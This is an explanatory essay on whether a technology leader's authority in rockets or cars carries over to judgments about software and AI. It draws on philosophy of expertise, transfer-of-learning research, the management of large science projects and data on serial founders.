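# Whether a technology leader's authority in one engineering field carries over to software and AI

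## Expertise, authority and credibility

On 31 August 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, wrote on X that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, as the Free Press Journal reported in *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026). A reader who knows that SpaceX lands its rockets but cannot judge machine learning has to decide how much weight to give the claim.

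People who have built rockets, cars, chips or consumer devices often speak in public about software and AI, and many journalists, investors and legislators treat them as authorities on both. Whether they should depends partly on how far skill in one engineering domain carries over to another. A domain here means a set of problems with its own methods, evidence and practitioners. Psychologists, sociologists, economists and philosophers have each studied part of this question. Much of the confusion in public argument comes from failing to distinguish between what a leader knows, what the leader's organisation achieves and what the public believes about the leader.

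### Three properties that come apart

Expertise is what a person can do. Authority is the standing to be heeded, whether from office, ownership or reputation. A speaker has credibility if people actually believe them. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) separates expertise from credibility by distinguishing objective from reputational experts. An objective expert holds a large stock of true beliefs about a domain and can apply them to new questions. A reputational expert is someone many people take to be an objective expert, rightly or wrongly.

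The sheep farmers of Cumbria, in northern England, had expertise without authority or credibility. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident spread radioactive fallout over their hills, government scientists had to decide how to manage the flocks. The farmers knew how sheep and rainwater behave on that ground and had farmed beside the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant for decades, but the scientists were reluctant to take their advice. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) draw on Brian Wynne's fieldwork to conclude that the farmers' knowledge exceeded the scientists' in some respects.

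Authority has long existed without expertise. Thomas and Buckmaster (2013), in *Expertise and public policy*, a guide for the Australian parliament, note that early societies consulted some people about planting times and cures because of their rank rather than any special knowledge. A modern counterpart would be a chief executive whose engineers carry out a design decision they all think is wrong. He has authority over the design but lacks expertise and credibility on that decision.

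A well-coached witness may have credibility without expertise or authority. The legal scholar Scott Brewer, whom Thomas and Buckmaster quote, warned that persuasiveness is a less reliable sign of good grounds when listeners cannot judge the content for themselves, and that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it. Musk plainly has authority over the AI work in his own companies and credibility with a very large audience, but neither establishes what he knows about AI.

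Scholars also disagree about what expertise is. In Goldman's strict sense, someone who is largely wrong about a field's main questions is not an expert in it, though he allows a weaker sense for someone who knows the evidence and the state of the debate. Collins, in *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups*, leaves truth out of the sociologist's account. He and Evans hold that expertise comes from experience among practitioners, and that experts can disagree and all still be experts. Their definition is more usable for a listener in 2026, who can find out which people have worked in the field but cannot yet know which AI researchers are right about the end of 2027.

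### Doing the work and talking about it

Collins and Evans drew their best-known distinction, between interactional and contributory expertise, from their own work as sociologists. Sociologists who set out to study a science begin with no expertise in it. With time they may gain interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the scientists, but they rarely gain contributory expertise, which is enough to add to the science.

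The same distinction applies in engineering. Someone who designs a rocket engine's turbopump, tests it and works out why a bearing failed has contributory expertise in propulsion, as someone who can train a model and find out why a training run went wrong has in machine learning. A programme manager who has sat through the pump team's reviews for years may have interactional expertise, which is enough to follow every argument and ask the question that exposes a bad assumption, but not to design a pump. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, an outline of the pair's later book *Rethinking Expertise*, gives an everyday example: an architect can recommend tiles without ever having laid one.

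Practitioners do not always think much of their managers' expertise. Collins and Evans quote a scientist on a gravitational-wave project who complained that after two years the project manager still did not know what the detection method involved. An opposing manager replied that running such a project is also technical work, and harder than the laboratory kind. Collins and Evans largely side with the manager. They credit good project leaders with interactional expertise in the sciences they coordinate, contributory expertise in management, and "referred expertise", which is gained by doing real work in a related field and applied indirectly in the new one.

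Nobody can gain interactional expertise by reading alone. Thomas and Buckmaster describe the levels below it on the scale in *Rethinking Expertise*: isolated facts like those printed on beer mats, then the understanding that comes from popular books, then knowledge of the research papers. People at the upper end of this group are prone to overrate themselves. Getting through difficult papers feels like mastery, but a reader with no contact with the researchers cannot tell which papers the field takes seriously.

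Collins had spent so long among gravitational-wave physicists that he thought he could pass for one, and he and Evans proposed a test. An expert in the field puts non-mathematical questions to several physicists and one sociologist, and the sociologist counts as fluent if his answers do not give him away. The reviewer in Physics World's *Spot the physicist* doubted that mathematics should be excluded, because a working experimenter in the field told him it was central to the job. He also argued that a physicist from another specialism would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a fluent sociologist could. These are good objections to treating fluency as a qualification for judging research, but they do not help ordinary listeners judge a speaker. A podcast interview also contains no mathematical questions, and its audience does not know the right answers, so a founder who has picked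 up the language of machine learning from his staff sounds much like one who could do their work.

### Credentials, experience and track record

Collins and Evans classify experts in *Rethinking Expertise*, but a 2008 review in American Scientist objected that their scheme does not help a juror or a patient decide which fields bear on a question or whom to trust. Collins and Evans do offer three outward signs of expertise (credentials, experience and track record), but all three have gaps.

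A credential shows that an institution once judged its holder competent. Some people have expertise without credentials because they learned by doing, such as the Cumbrian farmers or a programmer without a degree. Credentials also don't show which side to trust in long public disputes, because both sides can have them. The philosopher Neil Levy (2024) points out in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that the campaigners who sowed doubt about climate science had Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, among their allies. A credential also applies only to the field in which it was earned, so a doctorate in aerospace engineering is evidence of ability but very little evidence of knowledge about neural networks.

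Collins and Evans prefer to judge expertise by experience, because nobody acquires specialist skill without it. Experience alone is not enough, however. They remark that a person may have huge experience of lying in bed in the morning without being an expert at it, and that an astrologer may have mastered a difficult craft that still has no place in a technical decision. With company founders, the usual problem is that the job title doesn't show what their experience consists of. Someone who has run a firm with an AI laboratory for ten years might have spent that time arguing over model designs or raising money.

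A track record is the full list of a person's checkable claims or projects of one kind, with the outcome of each. Thomas and Buckmaster report that Collins and Evans rank track records above credentials. But new fields have no long records to consult, and records are least clear where experts disagree most deeply. An outcome can also prove less than it seems to. In Levy's example, a mechanic replaces a car's brake pads. If the new pads work, the customer knows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. A leader's record is harder to judge because most of it is other people's work. Thousands of employees contribute to a rocket landing, and the public does not see who made which decision.

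### Goldman's problem

Goldman asks what a listener can do who has no usable opinions of his own in a domain and hears two apparent experts contradict each other. Can he have good reason to trust one over the other while remaining a novice? The puzzle goes back to Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether a layman can tell a real doctor from a pretender. In recent philosophy John Hardwig had answered that a layperson's trust in experts is necessarily blind. Goldman thinks this too bleak. A novice may lack the expert's reasons for a conclusion and yet have reasons to think that the expert has good ones. He lists five places to look for them:

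- the arguments each side gives, and how well each answers the other;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals by people able to judge the experts, including formal credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their past track records.

Thomas and Buckmaster observe that the same evidence can be used when there is only one speaker to assess, as is usually the case when someone reads a founder's post.

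Goldman is cautious about judging expertise by how well people argue. If one speaker keeps making rebuttals that the other cannot answer, that is some evidence of superior knowledge, but quick, smooth answers may only reflect practice in debating.

Goldman uses probability theory to show when agreement should add to a listener's confidence. Suppose that an expert, X, believes a hypothesis, H. How far this should move a listener depends on the probability that X would believe H if it were true, divided by the probability that X would believe H if it were false. If these are 0.8 and 0.4, the ratio is 2, and a listener who began at even odds should now put H at about 67%. If a second person, Y, is equally reliable and reached the same view independently, the ratios multiply to 4 and the listener should move to 80%. But if Y repeats X's opinions nine times in ten whether they are true or false,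 the ratio for Y's agreement is 0.9 divided by 0.9, or 1, and the listener should stay at 67%. On this reasoning, ten founders who all took a forecast from the same source provide no more evidence than one. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind Goldman's argument does not hold in general and that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Even so, a listener who hears many people agree has reason to ask how they came to their view.

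Interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Musk founded the AI company xAI and has a commercial interest in how investors see the technology's future. This is a reason to discount his forecast somewhat, but not to think it false.

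Goldman believes that track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise, because a claim that only specialists can assess today may later become one that anybody can check. Few people can calculate whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but everyone in Santa Fe that day will know whether it happened. Goldman also cites the moon landing. Engineers could have tried indefinitely many sequences of steps, nearly all of them wrong, so the people who found one that worked must have known something. This is the best argument for taking a rocket builder seriously, and it is a strong one. But Goldman infers expertise in the same domain as the success, and credits it to the people who found the answers. The moon landing does not show that a team's leader shares its expertise or that expertise in rockets extends to software, and relying on a rocket company's chief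 executive for an opinion of AI requires both.

Levy doubts that the five kinds of evidence help where novices most need them. To tell whether experts agree independently, or whether a funding source has distorted their work, a novice must already understand how the field operates. A novice who judges such matters is doing much the same as an expert who judges questions outside his own field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. Levy thinks people actually use the criteria to extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones, so those who start with bad sources end up with more of them. His argument is persuasive for the cases he mainly has in mind, long-running disputes such as the one over climate change, where well-funded parties work to obscure the evidence. A prediction with a date should be easier to judge, provided its wording is clear enough to settle whether it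 came true. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) compares the August post with one of Musk's guesses from April 2024, that AI smarter than any single human would probably arrive around the end of 2025. Marcus, a persistent critic of such forecasts with a public position of his own to defend, counts the earlier guess as wrong, though someone could still dispute that by arguing over what "smarter" means.

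### Four kinds of claim about AI

Technology leaders make several kinds of statements about AI, often at the same time, and each kind requires different abilities. Authority in another engineering field may therefore carry over to some kinds but not others.

| Kind of claim | Example | What a sound claim requires |
|---|---|---|
| Technical judgment | Cameras alone give a self-driving car enough information | Contributory expertise in the relevant part of AI, or good use of people who have it |
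| Decision about running a project | The laboratory should buy more chips before it hires more researchers | Skill in management, and enough interactional expertise to follow the staff |
| Forecast | AI will do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027 | Knowledge of the trends, and confidence that matches the share of past forecasts that came true |
| Policy view | Governments should license the largest AI models | Sound technical premises, and a judgment about which risks are acceptable |

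A rocket or car builder's skill seems most likely to carry over to project decisions, since hiring, scheduling and purchasing have much in common across industries. It seems less likely to carry over to technical judgments. Collins and Evans even say that scientists have nothing special to offer on technical questions outside their own specialisms, though the Physics World reviewer thought most scientists would strenuously contest this. Forecasts have the advantage that they can be checked against later events, and someone who is excellent at building a thing may be poor at predicting when it will be ready.

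Policy views differ from the rest because expertise can settle only part of them. Thomas and Buckmaster give the example of drilling for coal seam gas, where estimating the risks is a job for people with the relevant technical experience, but the public has a legitimate say in whether those risks are acceptable. A founder has the same standing as any other citizen to judge what is acceptable, but also has an owner's interests. A policy view usually includes a forecast and a technical judgment. If a founder wants governments to act before 2028 because they expect superhuman AI to arrive in 2027, a listener can accept either the prediction or the proposal without the other.

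## How much skill carries over from one field to another

Psychologists use the term "transfer" for applying a learned skill to a new task. Transfer is near when the tasks are closely related, such as flying two types of small aeroplane, and far when they are only loosely related, such as flying and investing. A rocket engineer who turns to software or AI is attempting something in between, and the research is less clear about such cases than about either extreme.

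### Shared elements

The psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth tested a small version of the belief, common among teachers at the time, that difficult subjects such as Latin strengthen the mind in general (*The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, 1901). Five people practised marking every word on a page that contained both e and s until they had improved considerably, and then tried other pairs of letters. Their accuracy rose most for s with p and for e with r, each of which shares a letter with the practised pair. Practice sometimes seemed to harm performance on related tasks. One person spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs and became 30% faster, with half as many errors. On other parts of speech, the same person was barely faster than before the training, and errors rose from 15 to 50.

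Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements, which psychologists now call the common-elements theory. An element can be a fact, a movement or a habit of thought. In a related experiment on estimating areas, one participant noticed a tendency to guess too low, and correcting for it also improved estimates of other shapes. By the same reasoning, an engineer who has learned to distrust her own schedules should find that habit useful in any field where work runs late.

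The evidence was thin by modern standards. Many of the tests had only one subject, and Thorndike and Woodworth warned against taking individual records too seriously. A larger weakness is that the theory has no rule for deciding in advance what counts as an element. For example, a rocket and a neural network can share many elements or almost none, depending on how abstractly one describes them.

### Measuring the distance

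Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, tried to make "near" and "far" more exact. They blamed a century of inconclusive argument on researchers who compared unlike things, and proposed nine dimensions along which transfer can vary. Three describe what a person transfers: the kind of skill, the change in performance that the researcher looks for, and the demands on memory. The other six describe the setting. Suppose a podcast host asks a rocket engineer when AI will replace programmers. Her setting changes in all six respects:

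- knowledge domain, from propulsion to machine learning;
- physical context, from a test site to a studio;
- temporal context, from the years when she learned her trade to the present;
- functional context, from making something work to informing an audience;
- social context, from a team that checks her reasoning to a host who probably can't;
- modality, from calculations and hardware to conversation.

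If the same engineer joined an AI team and rewrote its test procedures, the work would be much closer to what she had done before, even though the knowledge domain would be just as new to her.

Subject matter alone is a poor guide to how far apart two tasks are. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, compares two experiments in which students practised recalling what they had learned. Students applied facts about bat wings to aircraft design in one experiment, but in the other they failed to carry what they had learned from one idea to another in the same section of a textbook chapter on evolution. The two textbook ideas were less closely related than bat wings and aircraft wings.

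The same review divides transfer into three steps: recognising that existing knowledge is relevant, recalling it correctly and applying it. Experts have an advantage at the first step. When Michelene Chi and her colleagues asked people to sort physics problems in 1981, experienced physicists grouped them by underlying principle and beginners by surface details. A senior engineer might therefore spot a familiar principle in a new field that a beginner would miss, though this helps only if the principle holds there.

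### What chess masters remember

Research on chess shows why so much expertise stays where it was learned. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) gave a master, a strong amateur and a beginner five seconds to look at a position from the middle of a real game, with about 25 pieces on the board. The master then put about 16 pieces back on the right squares, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, playing strength made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions.

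The master evidently didn't have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that years of play had taught him to see familiar groups of four or five pieces as single units, which they called chunks. Someone who can hold only about five things in mind at once can then remember more than 20 pieces, but only in arrangements that occur in chess. The experiment was very small, with only three players, but its results on real positions agreed closely with earlier work by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot. Later experiments found that strong players keep a slight advantage even on random boards.

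An engineer who has studied hundreds of failed engine tests may likewise see at a glance from a pressure graph what went wrong. If the chess results are a guide, she probably could not read a graph of a neural network's errors during training as easily, even if the two curves looked similar.

### Training one skill and testing another

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of cognitive ability, but this may be because clever people are more likely to take up chess, not because chess makes people cleverer. To test whether training itself has an effect, *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) pooled experiments in which children and young adolescents received lessons in chess or music, or exercises for working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time. It measured the effects on other mental abilities and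 on schoolwork.

The overall results looked mildly encouraging but depended heavily on the comparison group. A passive control group carries on as usual. An active one is given a different new activity, so that excitement and high expectations affect it and the treatment group alike. The figures below are differences in standard deviations.

| Training | All studies | Against passive controls | Against active controls |
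|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | No separate figure | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

An effect size of 0.25 would lift an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, and one of 0.03 to about the 51st. Working-memory training did improve performance on other memory tasks, by 0.44 against active controls and 0.46 against passive ones. The experiments could evidently detect transfer, which appeared in tasks close to the trained skill.

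The chess figure rested on weak experiments, so Sala and Gobet (2017) ran a new test, reported in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* Among 233 Italian schoolchildren, one group had 25 hours of chess lessons, another had 25 hours of checkers and a third had only ordinary school. The three groups did not differ significantly in mathematics afterwards. The same paper describes a much larger English trial in which 1,965 pupils spent a year learning chess. A year later, they did no better in public examinations than 1,900 pupils who had not taken the lessons.

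Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, summarise their earlier analysis of 14 meta-analyses, which covered nearly 22,000 people, including adults of working age and older. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 before corrections and 0.00 once they kept only active control groups and allowed for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Jacky Au and colleagues have disputed that the type of control group matters, having found no meaningful difference between active and passive ones. Gobet and Sala reply that Au's team counted overlapping analyses as if they were independent and mixed near transfer with far. The second objection is strong, because the type of control group hardly matters for near transfer, so including it would hide a difference in far transfer.

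Barnett and Ceci raise a more basic objection, that a single average for far transfer is misguided because the studies differ in so many ways. Gobet and Sala answer that the effects barely vary from one kind of training to another once chance is taken into account. Their answer is convincing on whether a demanding activity sharpens the mind in general, but it does not settle how much skill carries over between two related professions, because the experiments did not test that.

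### From schoolchildren to senior engineers

An engineer with 25 years of experience has practised far longer than a child with 25 hours of chess lessons. Longer practice might produce more transfer, but research on expertise suggests the opposite, because knowledge tends to become more specialised as skill increases. The engineer is also moving between more similar fields. Chess and school mathematics share little beyond some arithmetic and geometry, while car engineers and programmers may use the same methods and even work on the same product.

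The experiments measure only what training adds to a person, not the ability they started with. Someone clever enough to design a rocket engine was probably clever before they trained as an engineer, and will still be clever when they study machine learning. The lack of far transfer is therefore no reason to think that such a person would learn the new field slowly. But it does undermine the common assumption that mastering one very hard subject prepares someone to judge other hard subjects.

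London taxi drivers resemble senior engineers more closely, because they spend years learning a difficult skill and then use it for a living. In *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments*, Woollett and Maguire (2010) showed 20 drivers and 18 other men a film of two routes through an unfamiliar Irish town. The drivers, who had 13 years' experience on average, were significantly better at putting landmarks in order along a route and at drawing a map of the town. The two groups scored similarly on reasoning and verbal ability, but people who complete the drivers' gruelling training may have had an unusually good sense of direction before they started.

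In a second test, the drivers learned routes that combined real London streets with "rebuilt" ones, which the researchers had photographed in Bath. They did significantly worse than they had in the unfamiliar town. Only the drivers took this test, because no control group knew London well enough. The drivers also saw photographs rather than film. With those reservations, the result suggests that experts may find a wholly new place easier to learn than a changed version of one they know. A car engineer may similarly have less trouble with something obviously new to her than with software that seems like just another car part.

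Specialists who move to a closely related area tend to keep only some of their skill. *No level up!*, a paper on video-game players, summarises studies of experts in medicine, political science and experimental design who worked on problems outside their specialism. These experts relied on general problem-solving methods, which were useful but did not fully replace specialist knowledge. A rocket engineer who turns to machine learning will probably lose more skill than a cardiologist who turns to neurology, because rocketry and machine learning have less in common.

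### When experience gets in the way

Psychologists call it negative transfer when an old skill makes someone worse at a new task. In the classic demonstration, participants measured out a given quantity of water using jugs of known sizes. The same simple procedure solved the first five problems, but the next one looked similar and needed a different procedure. Many participants declared it insoluble, while people who had skipped the first five solved it easily, according to *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*.

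The same thing can happen to professionals. *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise*, a paper on leaders who are also experts, describes three experiments with experienced tax practitioners and students on an introductory tax course. When the researchers introduced new rules, the practitioners did worse because what they already knew interfered with their reasoning, while the students learned the rules quickly and improved.

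Negative transfer is usually a problem early in learning, and people correct for it as they gain experience in the new field. A founder who does daily technical work in software for several years has time to lose the wrong habits, while one who only comments on software may never notice them.

Forest Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, uses "transitive expert error" to describe experts applying sound reasoning from their own field to another that looks similar but has different causes at work. Mars argues that familiar words and patterns bring a familiar explanation to mind. Because recognition feels as easy as it does in their own field, experts don't feel the uncertainty that would make them check, and other people's deference adds to their confidence. Mars expects the error to be worst when two fields share a vocabulary, when people press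 the expert for an immediate answer and when mistakes take a long time to show.

This is a plausible account of how a good engineer could go badly wrong about AI. It is also only a theory, and Mars states that the paper has no new data. Its boldest prediction is that in such cases experts will do worse than people who know neither field. To test this, one would have to give both groups the same problems and score the answers. Most of the evidence in the paper does something else:

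- Philip Tetlock's 20-year study of political and economic forecasts found that prominent experts did worse than less famous ones, which is a comparison among experts.
- Research on medical specialists found that surgeons recommend surgery more often than internists do for identical cases. This shows that training shapes advice, but not that a layperson would give better advice.
- A 1974 experiment by Stephen Reed and colleagues did, in Mars's account, find that trained people did worse than untrained ones. But they had practised one puzzle rather than a profession, and Mars describes the second puzzle as similar in structure and different on the surface, the reverse of the situation that the theory is about.
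- Laura Novick's work from 1988 supports the more cheerful half of the theory, that experts beat novices when two problems really do share a structure.
- Pamela Hinds's 1999 study is Mars's main authority for the claim that expertise blinds people, but Mars's account of the theory gives no scores from it for experts and novices in an unfamiliar field.

Mars's main case is the 2008 financial crisis, before which physicists and mathematicians had priced risk with methods from the physical sciences. Unlike particles, traders react to models of their behavior, and when many of them follow the same model, they can cause the crash it ruled out. The example illustrates the mechanism well, but it cannot show that novices would have done better because, as Mars acknowledges, novices would not have built such models at all.

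Experts can do worse than novices at a task that resembles their own, but Mars's claim that they "reliably" do worse in these conditions goes well beyond the evidence. The better support for it comes from the tax practitioners, though they were still working on tax, and from taxi drivers. Woollett and Maguire mention earlier tests in which taxi drivers were slower than other people to learn where objects lay on a table top and remembered less of a complicated drawing. But the same drivers did better than novices in the unfamiliar town, and the specialists in medicine and political science kept part of their advantage.

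### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein disagreed for years about expert intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, while Kahneman had studied confident professionals whose judgments were little better than chance. In a 2009 article, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have practiced for a long time with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighting often meets both conditions, but stock picking and long-term political forecasting do not. Kahneman and Klein added that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

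In *Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning* (LaFollette, Frank and colleagues, 2026), 241 young adults played a computer game in which colours and sizes showed how fast or valuable an object was. This code stayed the same for some players and changed every 50 moves for others, with the current version always on the screen. After five rounds, half the players switched to the other version. Players with the stable code had played more efficiently, but their performance suffered when they moved to the changing one. A short game is limited evidence about careers, but the result shows that a routine that works well in a stable setting can hinder performance in a changeable one.

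### Rockets and cars, software and machine learning

None of these experiments involved rocket or car engineers, so any comparison between the fields has to rest on the elements they share. Conventional software needs a separate column from machine learning because programmers write out its steps, whereas a machine learning system adjusts itself to examples.

| Element of rocket or car engineering | Conventional software | Machine learning |
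|---|---|---|
| Systems design: dividing a product into parts that fit together | Carries over well | Carries over to data systems and computing clusters, but hardly to the inside of a trained model |
| Optimisation: getting the most from limited mass, fuel or money | Carries over in part; the limits are now time and memory | The mathematics carries over; knowing what to optimise does not |
| Testing: provoking failures and tracing their causes | The discipline carries over; safety margins mostly do not | Carries over in part; causes are harder to trace |
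| Manufacturing: making many copies cheaply and well | Hardly carries over; a copy costs almost nothing | Hardly carries over to models, but well to building data centres |
| Statistical generalisation: judging from a sample how new cases will turn out | Seldom central | Central, and only the basic statistics carry over |

Two fields can both rely on optimisation and still pose different problems. An engineer who has planned a rocket's path by computer knows much of the mathematics behind neural networks, since both involve adjusting many numbers step by step to improve a score. The rocket's score might be the fuel left over, which is very nearly what the engineer cares about. The developer of a neural network wants it to do well on examples it has not seen, but the training score only measures how well it does on the training examples. A model can improve on those while getting worse on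 new ones.

Testing also differs. If a car's brakes hold on a steep hill with a full load, an engineer can be fairly sure they will hold on a gentler slope with the car half empty. The same physics governs both cases, and she can add a safety margin by making the parts stronger than they need to be. A program has no such margin, because one wrong character can stop it. A neural network that steers a car safely through a storm may still fail in light drizzle at sunset if its training examples included few such evenings. Her instinct to test the hardest case, which is sound for brakes, could therefore mislead her when she tests a neural network.

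Such differences are easy to miss because the fields use the same words. To a rocket engineer, a model is usually a set of equations that describe known physics, and validation means showing that a finished product does what its users need. In machine learning, a model is what training produces, and validation usually means testing it on examples the developers held back from training. A rocket engineer and an AI developer could talk for some time about whether a team had "validated the model" before noticing that they meant different things.

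Engineers also find and correct mistakes at different speeds in each field. An engine test may reveal a design flaw within seconds, but the next engine can take months to build. Faults in cars take longer to appear, since a part may wear out only after years on the road. Ordinary software errors are the fastest to correct because automated tests can catch them in minutes, but a security hole may go unnoticed for years. In machine learning, a small experiment may give an answer overnight and a large training run may take months, while a rare failure may not appear until many people are using the system.

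Under Kahneman and Klein's conditions, an experienced rocket engineer's hunch about an engine deserves a good deal of trust, because combustion obeys the same laws in every engine and bad guesses soon become apparent. She could develop good instincts about ordinary software fairly quickly if she wrote and tested programs herself. Machine learning would take longer, because its methods change every few years and what works for a small model may fail for a large one. Long-range forecasts about AI would give her the least to learn from. Someone who predicts in 2026 what AI will do by the end of 2027 finds out only once, more than a year later, whether the prediction was right, and by then newer systems will have replaced the ones it was based on.

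## What leaders take with them into a new industry

An engineer who enters a new field as a leader may never have to do its work herself. She has to choose among the plans of people who do, and choose well enough that they keep working for her. Changing fields could therefore be easier for her than the research on individual skill suggests. Sociologists have studied how the heads of large scientific projects make such choices, and economists have counted how often founders and executives succeed a second time.

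### Directing a science without having practised it

Collins and Sanders (2007), in *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'*, ask how the director of a large new scientific project can make technical decisions that researchers accept and respect when he has never done research in the sciences involved. From interviews with two such directors, they conclude that the directors combine interactional expertise in the new science with referred expertise from an earlier one. Someone who has built one large detector knows how prototypes fail and schedules slip, and can recognise both problems when building a detector that works on different principles.

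Gary Sanders, the paper's second author, had done the job himself. In the oral history *Gary H. Sanders* (Sanders and Cohen, 1998), he recalls helping to build a particle accelerator at his New York high school, where he chaired the student committee in charge of it. He took his doctorate under the physicist Samuel Ting, whose group in Hamburg met three times a day, seven days a week, and says he learned there to plan carefully and check everything. He then worked on particle experiments at Los Alamos and later, with the physicist Barry Barish, on a detector for the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993. In 1994 Barish took over LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, and brought in Sanders as project manager.

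Sanders had spent his career on particles, while LIGO uses laser beams to look for gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space. But much of the project had little to do with particles or gravitational waves. According to a LIGO presentation, buildings, clean laboratories and a vacuum system made up two-thirds of the construction project, and the detectors only one-third. Barish later told CERN Courier that LIGO already had plenty of people who understood the physics and the use of interferometers, the instruments that compare the beams. Its main difficulty was finding people to develop the most advanced technologies, and it also needed stronger engineering and project management.

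Sanders could be very useful to LIGO because other people supplied the knowledge he lacked. A rocket builder who sets up an AI laboratory could be useful in the same way. Her experience with contractors, power supplies and late deliveries may get a data centre built months sooner, while her researchers decide what to train in it.

Sanders moved again in 2004, to the Thirty Meter Telescope, a planned observatory. He managed its design and construction for nearly 17 years, according to Caltech's *Gary Sanders Retires from Managing Thirty Meter Telescope*. His long tenure is some evidence that astronomers, too, respected his decisions, but weaker evidence that the decisions were right, since the telescope was still unfinished when he retired. Similarly, the two directors' accounts in *They give you the keys* can show how directors think they do the job, but not how often a director with referred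 expertise chooses better than one without it.

### Two kinds of referred expertise

The Physics World reviewer of *Rethinking Expertise* complained that Collins and Evans had not developed the idea of referred expertise, although their low opinion of scientists' authority outside their specialisms depended on it. He pointed out that they can be right only if the general lessons of working in one science are worthless in another, and in that case it is hard to see what LIGO gained from a particle physicist.

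In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) responded to other critics but also filled part of this gap by dividing referred expertise into two kinds. "Technical referred expertise" is technical knowledge from one field applied to the problems of another. It requires an understanding of both, so the newcomer must have at least interactional expertise in the new field. "Referred discrimination" is skill in judging people, and it requires no knowledge of the new field. Their example is a manager who has learned that scientists often insist that their favourite approach is simple and ready to use and that rival approaches will never work. A good manager knows when to discount such claims in any science.

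Suppose a car engineer takes charge of a team training a neural network, and the team asks for three more months because the model has stopped improving. She may remember that the last two delays also began with a request for three months, and that the person asking has never admitted that a design was wrong. The ability to judge a request this way is referred discrimination, and she has it on her first day. She may also wonder whether the team is adjusting too many settings at once, as her engine-tuning group used to. That could be a valuable suggestion or a silly one, and she can't tell which until she has learned enough about training neural networks to see whether the comparison holds. She has technical referred expertise only once she can do that.

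A leader can also be indispensable with neither. Collins and colleagues place ordinary management skills, such as scheduling, accounting and spending decisions, somewhere between two other contributions to a laboratory. A specialist solves a set of equations without needing to know what they are for, and a driver delivers the heating oil. Nobody would consult the driver about gravitational waves, even though the laboratory could not function without the oil.

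The division makes the idea more precise but doesn't fully answer the Physics World reviewer. He would trust a physicist to referee a paper from another specialism by relying on general skill with mathematics, instruments and data. This skill isn't technical referred expertise as the 2016 paper defines it, because the referee isn't fluent in the specialism, and the referee is judging a paper rather than a person. A rocket engineer who finds a statistical mistake in an AI paper would be in the same position. The division also doesn't measure how much either kind of expertise improves a decision. The best available evidence on that is about business results, which are easier to count than good decisions but have many other causes.

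### How often founders succeed again

Start-ups offer much larger samples than telescopes do, and many founders start more than one. *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) covers 8,753 founders of 3,796 companies that had raised venture capital, which is money that professional investors put into young firms in return for shares. The companies entered the data by 2000, and Gompers and colleagues counted one as a success if it had gone public, or filed to do so, by December 2007. Of the founders, 708 had started more than one such company.

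The table shows the estimated chance of success for companies that are otherwise average in such respects as location, age and their investors' experience. The last column comes from *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*, a summary that Josh Lerner, one of the paper's four authors, wrote before the paper appeared in print.

| Founder's history | Published paper, by founder | Published paper, by company | Lerner's earlier summary |
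|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded before | 30.3% | 30.7% | 30% |
| Failed before | 21.8% | 21.3% | 20% |
| First venture | 20.9% | 17.1% | 18% |

Previously successful founders lead in every version, by between 8 and 14 percentage points. Having founded a company seems to matter much less than having succeeded at it. When Gompers and colleagues counted founders rather than companies, those who had failed did no better the next time, statistically, than first-time founders. Even this comparison may overstate how well failed founders do, because the least capable of them probably never raise venture capital again and so drop out of the data.

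Founders who succeeded repeatedly did so partly through good timing. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52% went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. Gompers and colleagues used such differences to separate how well other companies from the same industry and year did from how much better or worse the founder's first company did than those companies. Both measures helped predict how the founder's next company would do. Founders whose first company started in a favourable industry and year (the 75th percentile) had a 30.5% chance of succeeding with their next, compared with 23.7% for those who started in an unfavourable one (the 25th percentile). For performance relative to other companies, which the paper calls managerial skill, the chances at the same percentiles were 30.5% and 23.4%.

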